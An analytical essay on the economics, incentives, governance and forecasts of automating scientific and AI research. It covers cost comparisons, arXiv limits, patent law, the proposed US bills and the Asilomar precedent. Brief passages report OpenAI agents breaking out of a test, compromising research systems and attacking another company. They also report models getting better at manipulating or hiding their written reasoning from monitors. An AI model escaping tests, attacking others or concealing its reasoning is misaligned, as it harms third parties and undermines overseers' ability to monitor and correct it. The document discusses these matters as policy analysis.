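Partial automation could weaken the case for going further. If machines eliminate 18 months of desk work from a two-year project, further automation can save at most the remaining six months of waiting. The last improvements may also cost the most. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that, in most cases, doubling an image-recognition system's data, computing power and model size together less than doubles its performance. A laboratory might reasonably automate most of the work and keep a person for the last step.

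The calculation changes if the laboratory always has another project waiting. Before automation, halving the six-month wait would cut each project from 24 months to 21, so the laboratory would complete 14% more projects. Once the desk work takes almost no time, halving the wait doubles the number of projects it completes. A shorter wait is therefore worth far more after automation to anyone with a long queue of hypotheses, as many scientists in the survey seem to have. It still saves only three months for someone who wants a single result, such as a drug for one disease.

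Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing, so the bottleneck did attract effort, but that effort went into helping people keep up rather than replacing them.

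A bottleneck imposed by law needs a different remedy. AI could prepare an application for a clinical trial in minutes, but the laboratory would still have to wait for the regulator's answer.

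## Who is trying to automate science, and when it pays

A laboratory that can automate a step in its research may still have no reason to. It gains only if the machine costs less than a person for work of equal value, and running the machine is just part of the cost. Somebody usually has to check the output, and somebody bears the loss when a mistake gets through. The sum to compare is

running cost + cost of checking + (chance of a missed error × loss from that error),

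worked out once for the machine and once for the person, whose running cost is mostly wages.

Suppose a machine can analyse a dataset for $50, a statistician charges $2,000, and nobody checks either one's work. If the machine makes a serious error 5% of the time and the statistician 2%, the machine is cheaper on average as long as an error costs less than $65,000. In an exploratory study, an error might waste a week. In a drug company, the same error could send a useless compound into a clinical trial and cost millions, so the company should hire the statistician or pay someone to check the machine's work.

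### The bakery and the laboratory

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, that a task can be possible to automate but not worth automating. They identified 420 tasks in the American economy that computer vision, software that interprets images, might do. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a replacement would have to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost to build and run for five years.

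One example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food, so a camera that spotted spoiled ingredients would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across American businesses outside farming, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating.

The bakery is too small for automation to pay. Engineering and training data cost about as much for five bakers as for five thousand, so below a certain scale it is cheaper to employ people. Many laboratories are in the same position, with a handful of people using methods that few others share.

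*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, also considered automating only part of a task. It found that firms building their own systems would automate work worth about 11% of the wages for vision tasks, mostly through this partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier sells the same system to everyone.

Neil Thompson, who worked on both studies, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take decades for most vision tasks to become worth automating for firms. Language models have become cheaper much faster. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the units of text that models process) in less than two years. At 20% a year, a fall that large would take about 25 years. One general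 model can also serve chemists, historians and bakers, so no single laboratory has to pay to build it.

For these reasons, the 2024 figures are of little use for judging which desk work it now pays to automate. They are more useful for robots and instruments, which each laboratory still has to buy, adapt and maintain.

### What a machine's result costs

ScientistTwo, Google's system for improving on published machine-learning methods, is one of the few systems with a published cost for a complete piece of research. Nam and colleagues report an average of $3,765 over 33 problems from one conference. That figure includes language models and rented computers but not checking by experts. The system succeeded on exactly 33 of the 38 problems from that conference, so the average probably leaves out the failures. If failures cost as much as successes, each success cost about $4,700 at the system's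 overall success rate of about 80%.

An expert then has to check the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days per paper for this, and Anthropic's model uses a rate of $95 an hour. Checking therefore adds about $2,300, bringing the total to about $7,000.

The same $7,000 would pay a scientist for nine days, and few people could improve on a published method, run all the experiments and write the paper in that time. The machine therefore looks much cheaper if the two papers are worth the same, though this comparison leaves out what other researchers had already spent on finding the problem.

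Even so, Nam and colleagues warn that the price may keep academic laboratories from using the system. The warning makes sense because a professor whose grant already covers a student's stipend can't turn nine days of the student's time into cash to pay for it.

Checking results can also cost far more than producing them. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the first four weeks of their agent swarms, which they ran on a subscription, would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices. Checking the results would take roughly 160 working days, which at $95 an hour would cost more than $120,000, eight times as much.

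Experiments show the same imbalance on a smaller scale. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed small experiments in AI research and other agents carried them out. Each $100 bought 13 experiments that were sound, valuable and new. That is less than $8 each, so even a few minutes of an expert's time would double the price. Auditors judged 18% of the experiments unsound when Claude Opus 5.5 ran them and 3% when GPT-6.1 Sol did, a difference that isn't reflected in the cost of running them.

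More elaborate systems don't necessarily give better value. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a system may beat its rivals only because it spends more on computing. In the *rTaste* tests, a team of agents cost $23.93 per run and a single agent cost $15.31, and the teams produced slightly fewer good experiments per $100 than the single agents did.

Some projects need people throughout. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent ten weeks researching neural network design while a person supervised it for one or two hours a day during active periods. The researchers do not claim that this was cheaper than hiring someone.

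### Who pays for the mistakes

The obvious way to save money is to have AI do the checking. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that an expert takes about six minutes and costs $4.30 to check one factual statement, while a language model takes two seconds and costs about a third of a cent. An expert would need five hours to check a report with fifty statements.

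*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this saving is smaller than it looks, because a model that checks another model may miss the same errors. In this account, computing keeps making automation cheaper, but the cost of verifying the work depends on human time and falls slowly if at all. The amount of work machines can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check. Proofs that a program such as Lean can check are a partial exception.

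They add that a firm can profit from using unchecked output because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the loss. So a step can pass the cost test for whoever makes the decision even when it fails for society.

Science is especially vulnerable to this because a wrong paper may harm those who build on it far more than it harms its author. *The second half of harness design* cites an estimate that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on preclinical research (laboratory work done before human trials) that nobody can reproduce. People did nearly all of that work, so machines would add to an existing problem.

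### What OpenAI spends per researcher

AI companies now spend heavily on agents for their own staff. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers rather than its own costs, and they count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and people who build infrastructure.

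At $95 an hour, a scientist costs $760 for an eight-hour day. The median user's agents therefore cost nearly as much as an ordinary scientist, and the heaviest users' agents cost more than nine times as much. OpenAI's researchers surely cost more than $95 an hour, but the company doesn't say how much.

The company pays for the agents on top of salaries, so they have to add enough to each person's work to cover their own cost. Agents that cost $600 a day must raise the value of someone's work by 79% if that person costs $760 a day, but by only 15% if the person costs $4,000 a day. Agents are therefore a better bargain where researchers are expensive, which is one reason to expect AI companies to adopt them sooner than universities. OpenAI's spending is evidence that it finds agents useful to its researchers, but not that agents could replace them.

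### The programmes and their declared aims

Clark's list of organisations that say they want to automate AI research includes the largest AI companies as well as start-ups. Start-ups working on recursive self-improvement raised more than $3 billion in six months, according to Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion. Discovery Loop, co-founded by Jeff Dean, formerly of Google, raised $1 billion.

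Investors have put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence for the prospect of AI that can improve itself. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the money went into a single contract for computing power from Amazon. *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $4.65 billion by December. Huxiu noted in October that it had not yet shown a result anyone could verify, and that no company had got a complete cycle of self-improvement to work.

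Other start-ups, such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, are building laboratories in which AI directs robots. Governments have programmes too. Bisht and colleagues say the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are putting resources into autonomous AI researchers, though most declared aims are more modest than full autonomy.

| Who | Declared aim | Full automation or help? |
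|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Extensive automation of AI research, under human supervision |
| Anthropic | Automated researchers for AI safety | Automation of one part of AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Automate AI safety research "when feasible" | The same, more cautiously |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves itself | Full automation, of AI research |
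| Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences | AI scientists with their own robot laboratories | Automation of experiments and much of the reasoning |
| US Department of Energy (Genesis Mission, 2025) | Double the productivity of American research within a decade | Help for scientists |
| ARIA | AI scientists that plan, run and learn from experiments | Automation of most of the cycle, with people setting the questions |
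| Japan (Moonshot programme) | Robots that discover scientific principles by 2050 | Close to full automation, in natural science |
| European Union (RAISE, 2025) | Computing power, data and funding for scientists who use AI | Help for scientists |
| China ("AI Plus" plan, 2025) | Faster discovery through AI | Help for scientists |

The stated aims of these organisations are weak evidence of what they will do. A start-up seeking investors has reason to promise more than it can deliver, and a ministry that answers to scientists has reason to say it will help them rather than replace them. China's public money also supports work outside its published plan. Huxiu reports that a Shanghai government fund has invested in several start-ups working on self-improving AI.

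### Why the incentives differ between fields

An AI company that automates AI research can profit from its discoveries without selling them, by using them itself. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, so a discovery that made training 10% cheaper would have saved it $300 million. AI research also has expensive staff, quick tests and thousands of people using the same tools, so it passes the cost test more easily than almost any other science.

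Drugs and battery materials have buyers as well, but the money comes later and depends on patents and safety rules. Errors and equipment are both expensive. Companies in these fields have good reason to automate screening and analysis, but less reason to replace the few people who decide which candidates to trial.

The incentive to automate ecology is much weaker. A government may want to know why a bird population is falling, but nobody can sell the answer. Ecologists can use image recognition to count birds in photographs because companies developed it for other customers. A machine that chose the question, placed the cameras and visited the site would need equipment suited to each habitat, and developing that equipment would cost far more than all ecologists' salaries combined.

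It is hard to imagine anyone paying to automate the history of science. People read a history of chemistry to understand what happened, and a thousand more histories that nobody reads would add little. Historians can still use the same general models as programmers, so much of their searching, translating and drafting may become cheap. Visits to archives whose papers haven't been scanned won't become cheap in the same way. Fields like these may automate much of their work with tools that weren't designed for them and still be far from full automation.

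Bisht and colleagues call this pattern "technology-push", where researchers start from what a tool can do and look for problems that suit it. The alternative, "demand-pull", starts from what a field needs. Bisht and colleagues think AI in science is almost entirely technology-push, which fits Hao and colleagues' finding that researchers apply AI where data are plentiful.

Most mathematical theorems have no buyer either, but AI companies have still spent heavily on proving them. Gusev and Bernal Neira quote an outside estimate that OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations would have cost a customer between several million and ten million dollars, and may have cost OpenAI about one million. OpenAI has said it will not claim the problem's million-dollar prize. Presumably it was paying to test its model and show what the model could do. A field can therefore attract money because it makes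 a good demonstration, but that money may go elsewhere once the demonstrations stop impressing people.

The cost test also applies to universities, which must justify paying a researcher when the same salary would buy more results from agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira find the usual justifications weak. Making a person accountable, for instance, adds only a signature if that person can't check the work. They argue instead that a field needs people who understand what it produces, and that universities will have to choose to pay for this understanding because they wouldn't if they considered cost alone. Junior researchers produce the least per dollar, so groups trying to save money would stop hiring them first, and a generation later the field would have no experienced researchers.

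Gusev and Bernal Neira see one reason why demand for researchers might grow. In the nineteenth century, more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. If results become cheaper, more questions may become worth asking, and people may have to choose among them. Gusev and Bernal Neira call this a possibility, not a finding, since agents might make those choices too.

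### Competition

Companies and states might automate research even where it is unprofitable, because they fear a rival will do it first. There are signs of a race. Huxiu reports that Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent are working on self-improving AI at the same time as the American companies. Within a quarter, the start-up Mirendil went from a $1 billion valuation to reportedly negotiating one of $5 billion.

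But investors also crowd into a market when each expects to make money there. Huxiu's explanation is mostly of that kind: investors worry about diminishing gains from larger models and want an early stake in whatever comes next. A company that changed its plans because of a rival would be better evidence of a race. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run may be such a case, if Tristan Buckmaster's disputed account of how it began is right.

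OpenAI's behaviour last summer is mixed evidence on whether competition prevents AI companies from slowing down. After its agents compromised its own research systems in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, so competition did not rule out a short pause. In August it imposed stricter security on its Astra models, and the computing power they used for training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI may have reallocated it because of competition, or just because it didn't want to leave expensive chips idle.

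Rivalry between states has not always been enough to keep a technology funded. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner even though Concorde and its Soviet competitor were already flying. AI research may be different, because a country that fell behind could lose military as well as commercial advantages. Fear of that could keep governments funding it after investors lost patience, but it wouldn't give them a reason to automate fields like ecology, which offer little of either advantage.

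## Reasons to hold back, and who can enforce them

Competition pushes companies and governments to automate research sooner than they otherwise would. Some people who think full automation is possible want to limit, delay or refuse it, and a few of them work at the companies building it. They worry about what science is for, whether anyone could control AI that improves itself, and how journals and archives would cope.

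### What science is for

Konrad Hinsen, who works at a French biophysics institute, thinks the debate about automation neglects why people do science. *Automating science* (Hinsen, 2026) describes science as a collective effort to accumulate reliable knowledge, some of which exists only in people. Like Polanyi, Hinsen thinks nobody can learn a science from books alone. If every chemist died, he says, their books would become unintelligible, like ancient documents in a script nobody can read. Training new scientists and re-examining old results therefore matter, as well as finding new results.

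Hinsen then imagines a network of computers and robots that does all research and answers people's questions. Most people couldn't check its answers, so they would rely on experts who had studied how it works. But if the network did all the science, no such experts would be left after a few decades, and our grandchildren would have no good reason to trust it.

Hinsen adds that nobody proposes going this far. But Japan's Moonshot programme comes close in natural science, and the problem could begin well before automation is complete, in any field that stops training people because agents are cheaper. A better answer to Hinsen is that people can rely on a result they don't understand if they have an independent way to check it. Lean provides one for proofs, as long as somebody still understands Lean. A forecast of the climate in 2080 can't be checked independently in time to be useful. Hinsen's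 argument is strongest in fields like climate forecasting, where judging a result takes the same expertise as producing it.

In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a related argument about their own subject in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem was a good measure of understanding because it usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. AI can supply a solution without any of this happening. The medallists add that mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills, not because anybody needs the answer.

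Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes. He began by looking at the differences between neighbouring cubes, to see why none of them was a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have differences of 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of other powers also leads to a constant. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

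Gowers still refused to sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says that some mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the other way round. He doesn't want to tell those who put solving problems first that their attitude is wrong. If he is right, the companies' goal is closer to what some mathematicians want than the medallists suggest, though that is little comfort to people who wanted to solve the problems themselves.

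Other critics question what the medallists mean by understanding and whether mathematicians have valued it as much as they say. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal. But he says universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what universities chose to reward.

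Doğan's criticism suggests a remedy that doesn't require stopping AI. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for new and compelling explanations, much as they have received it for proving open problems. Grant Sanderson makes popular videos about mathematics, so he has some stake in the idea, but it would reward the work that the medallists fear losing. It would help less if AI also learned to write the best explanations.

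### Patients and delay

The usual reply to arguments about the purpose of science is that patients need cures, whoever finds them. Aspirin relieved pain for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If automated research led to a treatment that prevented 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 100,000 more deaths.

Hinsen anticipates this reply and thinks most versions of it are fallacious. He says the harms of language models, such as their use of energy and of other people's writing, have been observed, whereas the promised cures are speculation. Clinical trials would still be slow, and an oncologist has to trust a treatment before it helps anyone. These are good reasons to expect cures later than enthusiasts hope, but even a small gain in speed could save many lives. Hinsen accepts that language models probably do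 speed up some useful research. He doesn't use them himself, and describes his own subjects, which include the reproducibility of research, as important but not urgent. A cancer researcher would find it harder to justify not using them.

But helping patients is not a reason to automate astrophysics. Hinsen recommends an essay by the astrophysicist David Hogg, who argues that the main value of research in his field is maintaining a community of researchers, and that automating it makes no sense. Someone could agree with Hogg about astrophysics and still want machines to search for drugs as fast as possible.

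### Losing control of self-improving AI

The case for slowing AI research itself rests on safety. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It considers this one of several possibilities. Models might instead discover better methods of alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend.

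Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It expects that it would pause if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. That would take an agreement between companies in several countries, with rules about what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. It would also take a way to detect cheating, which Anthropic thinks is harder than in nuclear arms control. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses computers that have many other purposes, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries spent decades building the trust and inspections behind earlier treaties, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

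In September OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), explains part of the difficulty. OpenAI's models reason in writing before they act, and the company reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. It tries not to reward or punish what the models write there, so that they have no incentive to hide anything. But Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

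A company that can't tell what its automated researchers are planning has a strong reason to keep people involved. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. He says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because the proposed response to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more of it. The argument isn't circular if each new model helps defenders more than attackers and its developer can control it. Nobody has established either condition, and Pachocki himself says that the need for defence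 must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Even if a pause in training new models succeeded, much of science could still be automated. The yeast experiments at Chalmers used a language model from 2024, and a laboratory could keep building better robots and software around the models it already has.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in July 2026 after its agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. The pause didn't halt all research. Some work resumed under stricter controls, and some stayed on hold for longer. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

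So a company can restrain itself at real expense, but it can also lift the restraint whenever it likes. By early September OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical risk in cybersecurity.

When OpenAI then restricted its Astra models in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. The published percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power for the work OpenAI analysed, and that total use for this work fell by only about 2%. The restrictions were still useful because they moved work away from the model OpenAI considered most dangerous. But slowing AI research as a whole would require a limit on total computing power, or at least rules on how companies may use the computing power they free up.

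### Warning and racing at once

The companies that give these warnings are also trying to automate AI research as fast as they can. OpenAI published Pachocki's hope for a slowdown on the same day as its figures on how much agents were speeding up its work, and Kahn points out the contradiction. Pachocki says OpenAI concentrates on self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He says this doesn't mean he thinks greatly accelerating the research is right for the whole field. Anthropic similarly says that a pause by one company would do little besides change who is in front.

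This position is consistent, because someone can want everybody to slow down and still prefer to keep going if nobody else slows down. But a company that never intended to slow down could say the same thing. The companies' position would be more convincing if they supported laws that bound them along with their rivals.

Their record on that is mixed. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than an existing bill and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. To Hashim, business interests seem to have outweighed safety. Anthropic later said it would rewrite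 wording that would have overridden some state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

People with no product to sell have also issued these warnings, which some suspect are only marketing. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. Green (2026) says in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

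### What each measure can stop

People have already adopted or proposed several measures that would restrain automated research, but most of them apply only after the research is finished.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | What it can stop | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause | The company | Some of its research | Move the work to other models |
| arXiv's limit of two papers a month | arXiv | Publication on arXiv | Let co-authors take turns, or publish elsewhere |
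| The Leiden Declaration | Journals, universities and prize committees, if they adopt it | Academic credit for machines | Name a person who did little, or do without the credit |
| The rule that an inventor must be human | Patent offices and courts | Some of the profit | Name a person, or keep the invention secret |
| Licensing of advanced models (proposed) | A new US regulator | Release of a model | Use the model only inside the company |
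| Limits on how fast capabilities grow (proposed) | A new US regulator | The research itself | Train in secret or abroad |

arXiv is a website where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers before peer review, and volunteers moderate the submissions. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. In October it limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

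Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Growth had averaged about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit, but the limit clearly didn't reverse the trend. It does little to stop growth that comes from many people each posting one or two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents wrote 22 complete drafts within weeks, could post them all in six months by taking turns submitting.

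The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science on record to volunteers' time instead of to how much science people are doing. She thinks research with AI agents is still human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. But removing the limit would not give moderators more time, so papers would wait longer or receive less scrutiny. Her objection is a good argument for finding a better filter, which arXiv says it also wants.

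arXiv has a harsher penalty for careless use of AI, a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of it, such as references to works that don't exist. Specialists in research integrity told Times Higher Education for *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that they welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it on a large scale. A better AI system would also make fewer of the mistakes that give careless authors away.

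The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, concerns credit and openness. Among other things, it asks AI companies to meet the standards expected of academic research. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, complained to Scientific American that AI companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind a 2024 result in a peer-reviewed journal. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed the declaration by June, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it.

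The declaration reserves credit for humans, but companies don't have to agree. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists Claude as the author. A university could refuse to count a machine's theorem towards someone's promotion. That would matter a great deal to a young mathematician but much less to a company that wants publicity for its model.

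Patent law matters more to companies because it affects their income. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, both because the law requires an inventor to be a person. In the United States that person must also have conceived the invention, so owning the machine isn't enough. A drug company that fully automated its research might therefore be unable to patent the result, which gives it a financial reason to keep chemists involved.

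Thaler argued that refusing such patents discourages innovation. In practice the rule may block few patents, because patent offices usually accept an applicant's word about who the inventor was, and a rival who doubts it has to challenge the patent. Companies can also keep a manufacturing process secret instead of patenting it, and American law protects a new kind of drug from generic copies for about five years even without a patent. The rule has little effect on fields such as mathematics and ecology, where researchers seldom have anything to patent.

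The bills before the US Congress could affect the research more directly, but none of them was law at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. But a company could benefit from an automated AI researcher without releasing it, so that requirement wouldn't necessarily stop the company from building one.

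The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Only this last measure would let an outside authority slow the research itself.

Enforcing such a limit would require a good measure of capability, and evaluators struggle to write tasks long enough to test the best models. Most of the draft's provisions would also not take effect for 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double four more times before then. An American regulator has no authority over a company in China, which is why Anthropic and Pachocki want international agreement.

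None of these measures specifically forbids a machine from choosing a research question or judging the answer. A laboratory could lawfully automate all of yeast biology and publish two papers a month on arXiv under its director's name.

### The precedent of Asilomar

Biologists once held back their own research without waiting for a law. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, for example by giving bacteria genes from a virus that causes tumours. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions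 matched the risk. For some experiments this meant using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

The biologists had several advantages over anyone trying to pause AI research. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made the precautions mandatory for everyone it paid. A scientist who broke the agreement would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. AI companies pay for their own research and can profit from a discovery while keeping it secret.

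Berg's colleagues also knew what would allow them to resume their work. They could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and if it didn't, the most alarming accidents would be much less likely. OpenAI asks for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" before it proceeds with its largest runs, but researchers don't agree on how much evidence would be enough or what kind. Pachocki says one of the main ways of getting it is becoming less reliable.

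Asilomar is a precedent for a delay of seven months followed by regulation. The research then went ahead, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria. Human cloning is a better precedent for permanently refusing full automation, but governments have not had to work hard to prevent cloning because it is unreliable and few people want it. Many more people would want an automated researcher that worked.

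## Forecasts of when science will be automated, and how far to trust them

Published forecasts of when research will be automated range from before 2028 to the twenty-second century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but their dates differ largely because they are answering different questions. Hardly any have tried to predict whether people will use a machine scientist once someone can build one.

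### The main forecasts

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky estimated the chance that somebody would develop PASTA, AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published in January 2024. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answers to a differently worded question gave a 50% chance by 2116.

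The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts every month, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. Its AI questions often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions. The institute counts a system as AGI if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

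The forecasts with the nearest dates come from people at AI companies, including Clark's forecast of 60% or more by the end of 2028. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg has used that term for an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Most people can't do scientific research, so Minimal AGI could arrive some time before a machine scientist does.

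Hiroaki Kitano of Sony proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to develop, by 2050, AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries. King says progress is "ahead of schedule" but gives no probability of meeting the 2050 date. A Nobel-quality discovery doesn't require full automation. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, although people had chosen the problem it worked on.

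OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a prediction when the company announced it in 2025, but it is a target. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met its targets, and it concluded from its own measurements that it had built its "research intern" on time. It also says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, so whether it meets the 2028 date depends partly on that decision.

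| Who and when | Question | Answer | Ability or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | When will somebody develop AI that can do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology? | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 | Ability |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% by 2047 | Ability |
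| AI Impacts, other respondents in the same survey | When will all occupations be fully automatable? | 50% by 2116 | Ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80%; if so, median 2050 | Ability, in a product on sale; desk work only |
| Clark, May 2026 | Will AI research with no human involved happen by the end of 2028? | 60% or more | Mostly ability; AI research only |
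| King, August 2026 | Can AI make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050? | "Ahead of schedule"; no probability | Goal for ability |
| OpenAI, restated September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | **Target**; no probability | Ability, under human supervision |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | When will AGI arrive? | Within two to three years; no probability | Ability |
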